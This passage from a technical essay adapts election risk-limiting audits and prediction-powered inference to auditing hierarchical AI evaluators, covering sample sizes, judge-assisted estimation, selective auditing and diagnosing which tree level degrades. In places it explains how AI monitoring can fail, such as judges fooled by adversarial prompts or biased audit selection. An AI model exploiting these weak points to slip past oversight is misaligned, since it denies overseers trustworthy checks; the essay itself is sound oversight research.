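**The outcome must depend on a sum.** A vote total is a sum, so each ballot can change it only by a known amount. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* reduces many other voting rules to the same form by translating them into claims that certain lists of numbers average more than one half. A weighted rubric would fit this form, because each leaf adds its weight times its mark, but a free-text summary does not. A verdict that one flaw can overturn is like an election decided by a single vote, where the audit has to count every ballot.

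In ranked-choice elections, where the effect of one error is hard to calculate, auditors can count mismatches between the paper ballots and their records if they know a minimum number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result. This requires a larger sample. A designer who could prove that at least 15 nodes must be wrong to reverse a tree's verdict could use the same approach, with 40 clean audits out of 224. Nobody knows how to prove such a minimum for summaries.

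**The verdicts must be fixed before the sample is drawn.** In *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019), the first step of a comparison audit is for the voting system to commit to its reading of every ballot. If it could wait until after the draw, it could report the sampled ballots correctly and falsify the rest. AI evaluations can meet this condition easily. The operator saves every node's answer, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and only then generates the random numbers.

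Repeating the evaluation is a subtler danger. Rerunning an AI evaluator takes little effort, so after a failed audit it is natural to adjust the prompts, rerun the tree and audit the new verdict. Each audit has its own 5% risk of confirming a wrong verdict, so if five attempts all produce wrong verdicts, the chance that at least one is confirmed is about 23%. Election law avoids this by requiring a hand count after a failed audit, rather than another machine count. An editor who wants to allow five attempts should give each a risk limit of 1%.

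The list of leaves also needs protection. A computer can produce it in an instant, so the work that Fuller and colleagues are trying to reduce barely exists here, but the system under audit writes the list. Election auditors insist on *software independence*, which means that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. For a novel, the expert can open the book at a random page and look up the leaf that covers that page. This would reveal passages that no leaf covers, which draws from the log could never do. Draws from the log are still needed to find entries that correspond to no passage, so a careful audit would draw in both directions.

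**The expert has to be able to tell which answer is correct.** Election officials write the rules for interpreting marks before the audit begins, and most ballots are clear. Questions about a novel are less clear-cut. In the *Mind2Web 2* check, the human evaluator was wrong on nearly 4% of the leaves. If an expert wrongly overturned AI answers that often in the 60–40 example, about 2.25% of all draws would count against the verdict even if the AI had made no mistakes. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, the audit would then take around 150 comparisons instead of 31 (leaving out the credit for mistakes in the other direction). With that many comparisons, the expert might as well answer the sampled questions from scratch and ignore the AI's answers.

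Missed errors weaken the guarantee, while false alarms only waste time. If an expert recognises 80% of the wrong answers in the sample, 31 clean audits leave a risk of about 7.5%.

The record can also be wrong. Some voters choose their candidates on a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot, and most of them evidently don't check the printout. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* points out that auditing these printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome unless the correct outcome is defined as whatever the paper shows. Step audits have the same limitation because they check only the record, while a subtree audit goes back to what the record was meant to capture.

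**Someone must be able to count everything.** Recursive evaluation most clearly lacks this condition. Because a full hand count is possible, an election audit can guarantee that it will correct a wrong outcome with high probability and never overturn a correct one. The equivalent in recursive evaluation, a full expert review, might be feasible for one novel. For a large codebase or a corporate network, the evaluation is split into a tree of subtasks because a full review is impractical.

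### Stopping without a full count

The obvious substitute is for the expert to audit up to a fixed budget and withhold the verdict if there isn't enough evidence to confirm it. The risk limit still holds, because a wrong verdict has at most a 5% chance of being confirmed. But the audit no longer guarantees that a wrong verdict will be corrected, and some right verdicts will go unconfirmed.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar rule to single answers. When the AI judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict and refers the case to a person. The researchers use human-labelled cases to set the uncertainty threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen level. For a whole tree, the expert's audits would determine when to withhold a verdict, rather than the AI's own uncertainty,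 but the editor would face the same trade-off between wrong verdicts and missing ones.

How often an audit fails to confirm a correct verdict depends on the evaluator's errors and on the rule for continuing. Suppose that in the 60–40 example 1% of all the answers are wrongly yes, which is far too few to change the result. If the expert stops at 31 audits and confirms only a clean sample, the expert will fail to confirm 27% of such verdicts. If the expert instead does another 35 audits after finding one fault, and confirms if those are clean, the figure falls to 11%. The editor should therefore agree with the expert in advance on the risk limit, the budget and what happens after each fault. At a narrower margin of 50.5–49.5, the same error rate in the novel's favour makes the verdict wrong, because correcting those ten answers leaves only 495 yeses.

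The expert can also fix the number of audits and let the risk vary. In a 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, officials used SUITE and obtained a measured risk of 3.7%, the smallest risk limit at which their evidence would have let them stop. If the 1,000 questions split 55–45, at least 5% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the verdict, and the chance that 40 random audits would all miss them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. That is too high for a 5% limit, but the expert can report the figure and let the editor decide whether it is good enough for this book. The expert can't, however, choose the risk limit after seeing the result.

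## Can the AI evaluator's own scores reduce the number of audits?

Ballot-comparison audits need far fewer ballots than polling audits because they use the machine's record of each ballot. The AI evaluator's verdicts can similarly reduce the number of expert audits needed to estimate a quantity, rather than confirm an outcome. The AI first gives a verdict on every node, and the expert then gives an independent verdict on a random subset. The average difference between their verdicts on that subset estimates the AI's average error, and the editor corrects the AI's overall score by that amount.

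### Correcting the AI's average

Take the evaluation with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a novel, and suppose the AI answered yes to 600. The editor wants to know how many an expert would answer yes to. The expert answers 100 of the questions, chosen at random, with these invented results:

| | Expert yes | Expert no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI yes | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| AI no | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

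Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the corrected estimate is:

mean AI verdict on all nodes + mean of (expert − AI) on the audited nodes

The first term is 0.60. The expert's answer was lower than the AI's eight times and higher once, so the second term is −0.07 and the estimate is 0.53. The expert's answers alone would have given 0.55. The estimates differ because the sample happened to include 62 of the AI's yeses instead of the typical 60, and the correction allows for that.

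The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the AI is. Over many random samples, the second term averages out to the expert's mean on all 1,000 questions minus the AI's mean on them. Adding the first term, which is the AI's mean, leaves the expert's mean. If the AI had answered yes to every question, the first term would be 1 and the second would be the expert's sample mean minus 1, so the estimate would equal the expert's sample mean.

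The corrected estimate is more precise than the expert's answers alone. The expert's 100 answers have a standard error of 0.050. In the corrected estimate, the AI's mean is a fixed number and only the differences vary from sample to sample. Their variance is 0.09 − 0.07², or 0.085, which gives a standard error of 0.029. The 95% interval shrinks from ±9.8 percentage points to ±5.7. Without the AI's scores, an interval that narrow would take about 290 audits. (These figures ignore the small correction for sampling from a finite list.) The interval runs from 47% to 59%, so the editor still can't be sure that most of the true answers are yes.

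Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They call the measured error of the predictions the *rectifier* and use it to correct medians and regression coefficients as well as averages. Survey statisticians have long used the version for averages, which they call the "difference estimator". The method requires no assumptions about how the AI works, but in its basic form the AI must not have learned from the audited verdicts.

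If the expert agrees with the AI on every audited node, the usual interval has zero width, so the expert should use the limit for clean samples instead. After 100 audits without a disagreement, the expert can state with 95% confidence that the two would disagree on at most 3% of nodes, and therefore that the AI's score is off by at most three points.

### How much the AI saves

A poor AI evaluator can't bias the estimate, but it can add noise. If the AI answered at random, the differences between its answers and the expert's would have about twice the variance of the expert's answers alone, so the expert would need to do about twice as many audits as without the AI. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point about inaccurate automatic evaluation in sequential tests.

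Multiplying the AI's verdicts by a weight in both terms fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and that with the right weight the variance is never larger than with human labels alone. The best weight is near zero for a useless AI. In the example it is 0.84, which makes each audit worth 3.1 unassisted ones instead of 2.9.

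With the best weight and a large supply of AI verdicts, the number of audits needed is:

n = n* × (1 − ρ²)

Here n* is the number of audits that would give the same precision without the AI, and ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the expert's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the required number of labels falls by about ρ² × 100%.

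The supply of AI verdicts is sometimes limited. Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats this as a planning problem. If the AI has judged N nodes, Kim's condition works out to:

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N)

Suppose a study would need 200 expert ratings without the AI, and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings it needs 65 expert ratings, and with 400 it needs 93. It needs at least 60 expert ratings no matter how many AI ratings it has. The planner has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if that estimate is too high, the study will have too few expert ratings. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

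High agreement between the AI and the expert does not guarantee a high correlation, and this matters for step audits, where most nodes are sound. Suppose a separate AI checker passes or fails every step in the tree. It catches 73% of faulty steps and wrongly fails 4% of sound ones, which are the rates that Yeadon and colleagues found for Fable 5 on whole physics solutions. The formula then gives:

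| Share of steps that are faulty | Checker agrees with the expert | ρ² | Audits that replace 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 0.52 | 96 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.33 | 135 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.11 | 179 |

As faults become rarer, agreement rises, but the saving in audits nearly disappears. For rare faults, ρ² is roughly the share of faults the checker catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that are correct. When 1% of steps are faulty, false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

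The checker's scores don't reduce the number of audits if the expert wants a guaranteed upper limit on the fault rate from a clean sample. To show that fewer than 1% of the steps the checker passed are faulty, the expert still needs to audit 299 of those steps and find no faults, because the checker's output can't rule out that it missed every fault.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving is small in an important class of cases. In their setting, each of a model's outputs is right or wrong, and the goal is to estimate how often the model is right. The evaluator has true labels for n randomly chosen outputs and an AI judge's verdicts on as many others as they like. Dorner and colleagues considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from these data without modelling the individual questions.

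They first showed that none of these methods beats the weighted correction, so each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs. Such a judge can at most double the value of each expert label, however many verdicts it gives.

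This follows from the rule for rare faults. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are wrong and the judge errs on 1% of all outputs. If the judge catches every wrong output, all its errors are false alarms, so half its alarms are false and ρ² is about one half. Each wrong output it misses means one fewer correct alarm and one fewer false alarm, so half its alarms are still false, but it catches a smaller share of the wrong outputs and ρ² is lower.

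Suppose 100 outputs are wrong, and the judge makes 100 errors. If it catches 60 of the wrong outputs, it misses 40, so its other 60 errors are false alarms. Half of its 120 alarms are then false, and ρ² is about 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little.

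The limit assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model. But recursive evaluation relies on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues accept that their limit can be exceeded if this is true. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction in audits rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The limit also doesn't apply to the 1,000-question example, because the AI agrees with the expert on 91% of answers while the share of yes answers is only about 55%.

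Cutting the expert's work by more than half is harder with step audits. If 99% of the tree's steps are sound, a checker must be right more than 99% of the time to do it, and the required accuracy rises as the evaluators improve.

The proof of the limit assumes that every output has the same chance of being labeled, so a different way of sampling might also get around it. The expert could group nodes by the AI's score, sample from each group and combine the group averages. Dorner and colleagues found that correcting the estimate within such groups rarely improved on grouping alone by more than a factor of two. In tests by Liu and colleagues with ten groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%, because grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

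Even with newer judges, the savings are not reliably large. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of coding agents and found that AI judges narrowed the interval by only 5% when 80 tasks had true labels, equivalent to needing about 10% fewer labels for the same precision. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves little difference for a judge to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only marginal gains from the standard weighted method where AI and human preferences correlate weakly. First selecting the comparisons where the two were likely to agree worked better.

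### Letting the AI influence which nodes the expert sees

The AI's verdicts can also help decide where the expert looks. Each node then has its own chance of an audit, π, and the correction has to allow for the differences. The estimate becomes the average, over all nodes, of:

AI verdict + (expert − AI) / π if the expert audited the node, or the AI verdict alone if not

A node with a one-in-20 chance of being drawn counts 20 times when the expert draws it, because it stands for 19 others that the expert didn't see. If a node's true difference is d and its chance of being drawn is π, it contributes π × d/π = d on average, however accurate the AI is. The auditor may base the chance on the AI's confidence or on earlier audits, but must set it before seeing the expert's verdict, record it and keep it above zero, because the error of a node that can't be drawn never enters the estimate.

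Sending the expert only the nodes that the AI marks as doubtful breaks this condition. Suppose the AI marks 200 of 1,000 nodes as doubtful, and the expert audits all 200 and finds that 40 are faulty. The expert's results would be the same whether 0, 40 or all 800 of the other nodes were faulty, so the true fault rate could be 4%, 8% or 84%. Medical statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*. It arises, for instance, when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test.

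The audit record can even improve as the AI gets worse. If the AI becomes confident about nodes it used to doubt but judges them no better, the expert sees fewer faults.

Auditing one in 20 of the confident nodes at random removes the bias and adds 40 audits. On average, the expert will find two of the 40 hidden faults, and each will count as 20 faults in the estimate. The estimate is rough, though. The expert has about a 13% chance of finding no faults, and could then conclude only that at most about 7% of the confident nodes are faulty. The estimate is unbiased as long as every confident node has some chance of being audited, but it is precise only if that chance is reasonably large.

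Under Neyman's rule, each node's chance of being audited should be proportional to how much the expert's verdict varies among nodes that look alike to the AI. Gao and colleagues estimate this variation from earlier audits, starting with a round in which every item has the same chance. In simulations with 10,000 items and three AI judges, their method needed 620 human labels to narrow the range to ten percentage points, while four competing methods needed between 734 and 1,121.

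Gao and colleagues also made the judges worse in three ways. They shifted all the judges' scores in the same direction, raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and made all three judges fail together on about 8% of the items. The ranges still contained the true value at least as often as their stated rate, and the method still needed the fewest labels. Shared errors like those Hossain and colleagues measured therefore make this type of audit less efficient but do not invalidate it.

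The AI judges' uncertainty and disagreement were poor guides to which items to audit. Gao and colleagues compared audit rules while keeping the estimation method the same. Auditing items where the judges were unsure did about as well as giving every item the same chance of being audited, and auditing items where they disagreed did markedly worse. A learned audit rule reduced the number of labels needed by about 10%.

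Kim's calculations also suggest that a bad split of expert ratings between groups can add more ratings than the best split saves. In one example, AI ratings predict expert ratings well in one group of 500 items (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly in another (ρ² = 0.3). The best split needs 94 expert ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, giving every item an equal chance of being rated would take 101 for the same precision. A bad split, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195.

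Adaptive methods also do not always beat simple ones. On the 19 question-answering systems that Liu and colleagues studied, one adaptive method was more accurate than sampling with equal chances for 18 systems, but for only four was it more accurate than grouping by AI score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Another adaptive design reused its pilot labels in the final estimate, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

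### Limiting the errors that escape

An editor may care more about catching errors than about knowing the error rate, so that the expert can correct faulty nodes before the AI combines them. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the share of errors that go unreviewed below a chosen level, α. Without any information about where the errors are, keeping that share to at most 10% requires auditing 90% of the nodes.

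Their simplest method uses a confidence score for each AI decision and a threshold that moves:

1. If the confidence is below the threshold, the expert audits the decision. If not, the expert audits it with a small spot-check probability, γ.
2. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because that error stands for many unseen ones.
3. If one of the compulsory audits finds an error, the threshold falls slightly.

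Each error found moves the threshold by η(1 − π − α)/π, where η is a step size and π is the decision's chance of being audited. With α at 10%, γ at 5% and η at 0.01, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, and one found in a compulsory audit lowers it by 0.001.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are meaningless or an adversary chooses the decisions. The expected share of errors that escape differs from the target α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With the settings above, the numerator is 120, so guaranteeing a share within two percentage points of the target requires 6,000 expected errors. If one step in 100 is faulty, that means a stream of about 2,700 books. The guarantee is not useful for a single tree with two or three faulty steps. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that instead limits unaudited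 errors as a share of all decisions.

Three versions of the method were tested on AI responses to harmful requests. Human labels served as the correct answers, and eight votes by GPT-5.4 provided the confidence score. On SORRY-Bench, where 30% of 7,040 responses were unsafe, the share of unsafe responses that went undetected was close to the target. On StrongREJECT, which includes prompts designed to defeat automated judges, two of the three versions slightly exceeded the target. The method assumes that the expert recognises every error in an audited decision.

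### Replacing random checks with a model of the AI's errors

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not require every item to have a nonzero chance of being audited. Its method, SCALE, decides between two possible values for the share of good items, such as 90% and 95%. For each item, it can ask the AI, a person, or the AI first and then a person if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. It keeps a running measure of the evidence, much like the auditor's stake in an election audit, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In numerical experiments, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive.

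SCALE can draw conclusions from items that no person checks by using the rates at which the AI gives each report on good items and on bad ones. When those rates are unknown, Ham and colleagues estimate them from a pilot in which a person and the AI both judge every item, and allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. The pilot therefore replaces the random checks, and the result depends on the assumption that the AI's error rates have not changed since the pilot.

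Li's study shows how badly that assumption can fail. Li measured AI judges' error rates on one version of a coding agent and used them to correct the same judges' verdicts on the next version. The correction raised the typical error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches when the patches came from more capable agents, and the correction magnified this change because it divides by a measure of the judge's ability to tell good work from bad, which is below one. An editor who relies on a pilot should therefore run a new one whenever the evaluators change, even if the AI that checks them stays the same.

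## Can audits show which level has gone wrong?

An editor whose AI evaluators have become less reliable needs to know which of them to repair. The most useful figure is the step error rate at each height. *Level-specific degradation* means that this rate is higher at one level than at the others, or that it rises over time at one level. Answer error rates are a poor substitute, because they count a wrong answer again at every height it reaches. These invented figures show the difference:

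| Height | Wrong answers | Faulty steps | Wrong answers despite a sound step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 3 (root) | 30% | 18% | 12% |

The last column assumes that every faulty step gives a wrong answer. Height 2 gives wrong answers more often than the leaves do, but it makes the fewest mistakes of its own, and even a perfect model there would give wrong answers about 12% of the time. The editor should repair the leaves and the final step.

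Subtracting each level's answer error rate from the next one up gives increases of 4, 2 and 14 points, which here happens to show correctly where errors are added. This method fails if a level removes errors as well as adding them. A height-1 model that dropped every wrong detail it received, but made its own mistakes 14% of the time, would have the same 14% error rate as the model in the table.

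### Three verdicts on each node

A diagnostic audit adds a third verdict to the step and subtree audits. For each sampled node above the leaves, the expert:

1. reads the answers the node received and records whether the step from them is sound;
2. opens the book and records whether those received answers are right;
3. records whether the node's own answer is right.

| Received answers | Step | Node's answer | Likely explanation |
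|---|---|---|---|
| right | faulty | wrong | a fault at this level |
| wrong | sound | wrong | an inherited error |
| right | sound | wrong | something no single node could see, or a question nobody asked |
| wrong | sound | right | an error that disappeared on the way up |
| wrong | faulty | wrong | separate faults, or a bad input that caused a new one |
| either | faulty | right | a harmless or lucky fault |

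With only step and subtree verdicts, the expert can't tell an inherited error from a gap in the induction, such as the hero's reappearing sword. The extra verdict lets the expert tell the two apart and also estimate how often such gaps occur at each height.

If 10% of leaves are wrong and the errors are independent, 65% of height-1 nodes receive at least one wrong summary. In the table, only 9% of height-1 nodes take a sound step but still give a wrong answer, so most leaf errors do not make the height-1 answer wrong. The expert should therefore note which received answers are wrong and whether the node used them.

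At height 2, the extra reading takes around four hours. An expert who has read the whole novel can give the last two verdicts on any node in it, so it makes sense to finish all the step audits for a novel before reading it.

### Correcting the inputs

When both the inputs and the step are bad, the expert can correct the inputs and run the node again. For example, if a height-1 model receives the false report that the guard was bribed and also muddles its summary of the escape, the expert changes the report to say that the guard fell asleep. If the new summary is sound, the false report probably caused the muddle.

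*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this method on a system that writes captions for images. One component lists the objects and activities in the picture, another writes possible captions, and a third picks the best. Crowdworkers corrected one component's output, the system continued from there, and workers rated the new caption. Correcting the first component improved the results by 18%, the second by 3% and the third by 27%. The designers had expected the first component to matter more than the third.

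A correction can also make the result worse. In one of the paper's examples, removing a wrongly detected computer from the word list made the caption worse. The captioning model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it described a person instead. Similarly, a height-1 model that has learned to compensate for bad leaf summaries may do worse when those summaries improve.

A single rerun is weak evidence, because a model can give a different answer to the same input. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed tasks from multi-agent systems with the model's randomness setting at zero. The original failure recurred in only 68% of plain reruns. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and running the system live from there raised this to 81%. *DoVer* (2025) also tests a suspected cause by editing the relevant step and replaying the run.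 In a tree, the expert should run the node several times with the original inputs and several times with the corrected ones, keeping everything else fixed, including the earlier summaries in the model's context.

### When bad inputs cause new faults

Even a true step error may be caused by a problem at another level. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by having models keep a running total over many turns. They scored each update against the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the score is a step audit. They also rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors.

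With an error-free record, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the task caused some of the decline. Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy further. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. These errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because current evaluators generally reason this way, but a running total is much simpler than a summary.

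In records of agent runs, errors are much more common after a wrong step than after a correct one, but the records can't establish that one error causes the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, compared with 5.3% and 58.1% in computer use. Hard tasks would produce some of this pattern even if no mistake ever caused another, because errors cluster in them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a smaller gap in reasoning traces, with error rates of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

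The expert should therefore calculate each level's step error rate separately for nodes with right and wrong inputs. If the rate at height 1 is 3% with right inputs and 15% with wrong ones (invented figures), improving the leaves may do more good than retraining height 1.

A stricter approach counts a fault only when the earlier work it builds on has no faults. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scores three parts of a long task separately and measures the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error in the same part. Errors in recognising duplicates became more common as the task went on, but the model made no errors when updating a counter. A combined score would have hidden this difference. In a tree, the strict approach discards many audits. If a tenth of leaves are wrong, only about 35% of height-1 nodes have all ten leaves beneath them correct.

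### What happened at each height of the book tree

Wu and colleagues ran into this problem while training their book summariser. Each round of training changed the model, so it then produced summaries that differed from those it had learned to combine. They expected this drift to be worse later in a book and especially higher in the tree, but did not measure it systematically. They did find that further training at height 0 generally improved ratings at height 1.

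The labellers were judging single steps, so fewer inherited errors can't fully explain the improvement. Better leaf summaries may have been easier to combine. Or, since the same model wrote the summaries at every height, training on leaves may have made it a better summariser in general. Giving the old and new models the same leaf summaries would have distinguished between these explanations.

The same test would have helped explain why Wu and colleagues' last large model trained on full trees got worse at every height. They thought the model might have improved at the upper heights but looked worse because the lower summaries had changed. They also could not rule out a software bug or chance. They could not tell which explanation was right from the low whole-book ratings, because those ratings combine the faults of every level. The ratings of individual tasks had at least shown the decline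 before anyone judged the model on whole books.

If the errors turn out to come from the combining steps, giving those steps access to the source document may help. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify false statements. With Llama 3.1 models, adding context from the original document gave better summaries than merging summaries alone.

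### Where errors enter long agent runs

Studies of AI agents suggest that decisive mistakes happen early and become visible late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The median run length was 27 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors entered after a median of 18% of the run and surfaced about two thirds of a run later. In 37 of the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive step, the error entered before that step. An AI model annotated where the errors entered and surfaced, and its agreement with people was not checked.

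Leaves run before the nodes above them, so these results are a reason to check the leaves when a root answer is wrong. They don't show that leaves have a higher error rate, because both studies traced backwards from failures, and an early mistake can affect more later steps. Zhao and colleagues also found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. To compare error rates, the expert needs a random sample of nodes from both trees with correct root answers and trees with wrong ones.

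The last step of a failed run often doesn't show what went wrong. Of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 84% ended on a step that was correct in itself. An AI judge classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third, and the rest as results of earlier mistakes. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. An audit of a tree might likewise find several slightly weak levels and no obvious one to repair.

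### How many audits find the bad level

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To tell step error rates p₁ and p₂ apart with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the expert needs this many audits at each level:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 10%, the numerator is 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives 435 audits.

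| Rates to tell apart | Audits per level | Trees needed to supply them at height 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 18% | 78 | 26 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 145 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | 773 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | about 7,800 |

Each tree has only one root, so comparing the root with another level takes three times as many trees. The severe fault in the invented example is fairly easy to find, but a doubled error rate is not, and it gets harder to detect as the evaluators improve. With 75 audits per level, as in the earlier equal split, the expert would distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one only about one time in five.

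Extra audits at a level with many nodes can partly make up for a shortage of nodes at higher levels. If the expert audits so many height-1 nodes that their 5% error rate is known almost exactly, about 185 audits at height 2 are enough to detect a rate of 10% there. This reduces the number of trees needed from 145 to 62.

The expert should compare levels within the same books. A confusing novel raises the error rate at every height, and much of this effect cancels when the expert subtracts one level's rate from another's. It doesn't cancel this way when the expert compares this year's height-2 nodes with last year's, because the books are different. If results within a book have a correlation of 0.1, auditing all three height-2 nodes in each book raises the number of audits needed per year from 435 to 522, or 174 books.

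Four levels make six pairs. Testing each pair at the 5% level could produce at least one false alarm up to 30% of the time when all levels are equally good. Dividing the 5% by six gives each test a threshold of 0.83%. Detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% then takes 671 audits instead of 435. An expert who names one suspect pair before seeing any results needs only one test and no correction.

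A trend test also replaces the six comparisons with one, if the expert suspects that faults become more common towards the root. The *Cochran–Armitage test* calculates:

z = Σ xₕ(h − h̄) / √(p̂(1 − p̂) × Σ nₕ(h − h̄)²)

The sums run over the heights h. At each height, xₕ is the number of faults and nₕ the number of audits, while h̄ is the average height of the audited nodes and p̂ the overall fault rate. If 100 audits per level find 4, 6, 9 and 13 faults from leaves to root, z is 15/6.07, or 2.47, and a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 1.3% of the time. The largest difference between two levels, 4 against 13, has a p-value of 2.3%, above the corrected threshold of 0.83%.

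The trend test is a poor choice when fault rates are higher at both ends of the tree. In the invented example, with 10, 5, 4 and 18 faults in 100 audits at each level, its p-value is about 8%. A chi-squared test, which checks only whether the four rates differ, gives 0.2%. The expert should choose the test before the audit, since trying both and reporting the lower p-value is another form of multiple comparison.

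### Watching a level over time

Evaluators can also degrade gradually, for instance as new kinds of books arrive. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running score for each level. To watch for a rise in the step error rate from 5% to 10%, the expert adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, for each faulty step. For each sound step, the expert adds ln(0.90/0.95), which lowers the score by 0.054. The score starts at zero and never goes below it.

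This resembles the election auditor's stake, except that the bet resets whenever it falls below its opening value, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline.

If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 3, false alarms come about 1,200 audits apart on average while the rate stays at 5%. If the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm sounds after about 110 audits on average, or 37 books at height 2. The last time the score was zero is a rough estimate of when the rate changed. Four charts, one for each level, produce false alarms about four times as often as one. Raising the threshold to 4.4 more than offsets this but increases the average delay to about 175 audits.

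A rise on only one chart suggests that its level has gotten worse. If all four rise together, the books may have become harder or the expert stricter. To check whether the expert has become stricter, the editor can mix some previously audited nodes into each new batch without saying which they are.

### Certifying a repair

Suppose the expert finds 18 faulty steps in 100 root audits, and the editor's engineers change the prompt until all 100 roots pass. Those passes establish almost nothing about the error rate on other books, because the engineers chose the prompt for its results on these 100 roots. The prompt may contain special instructions for the 18 failures and still fail on 18% of other books. On a new random sample, 100 clean audits would put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

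Engineers can overfit without looking at individual faults. Suppose they try 20 new prompts, none of which changes the true error rate of 18%, and the prompts' faults fall on different nodes. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically show only about 11 faults in the same 100 roots. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeatedly using a test set to guide such choices can easily lead to overfitting to it.

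The simplest remedy is to freeze the repaired evaluator, run it on new books and draw a fresh random sample. The expert can use that sample to bound the new error rate, but not to show that the repair caused an improvement. If all four levels have a true error rate of 5% and the expert audits 75 nodes at each, the highest measured rate among them will be about 7.6% on average. A second audit of that level will probably find a lower rate even if nothing has changed. To measure the effect of the repair, the expert should audit the old and new evaluators on the same fresh books, without knowing which evaluator produced which answer.

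*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also describes ways to reuse a test set safely, including limiting how much its results reveal. In a simple version, the engineers learn only whether each attempt passed, and they stop at the first pass. Ten attempts can then share one hidden sample if each has a 0.5% risk of a false pass. At that risk, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 104 clean nodes instead of 59. Sharing the sample saves expert time mainly on yes-or-no questions, because every attempt can be graded against the same recorded answer. Experts would still have to judge each new summary.

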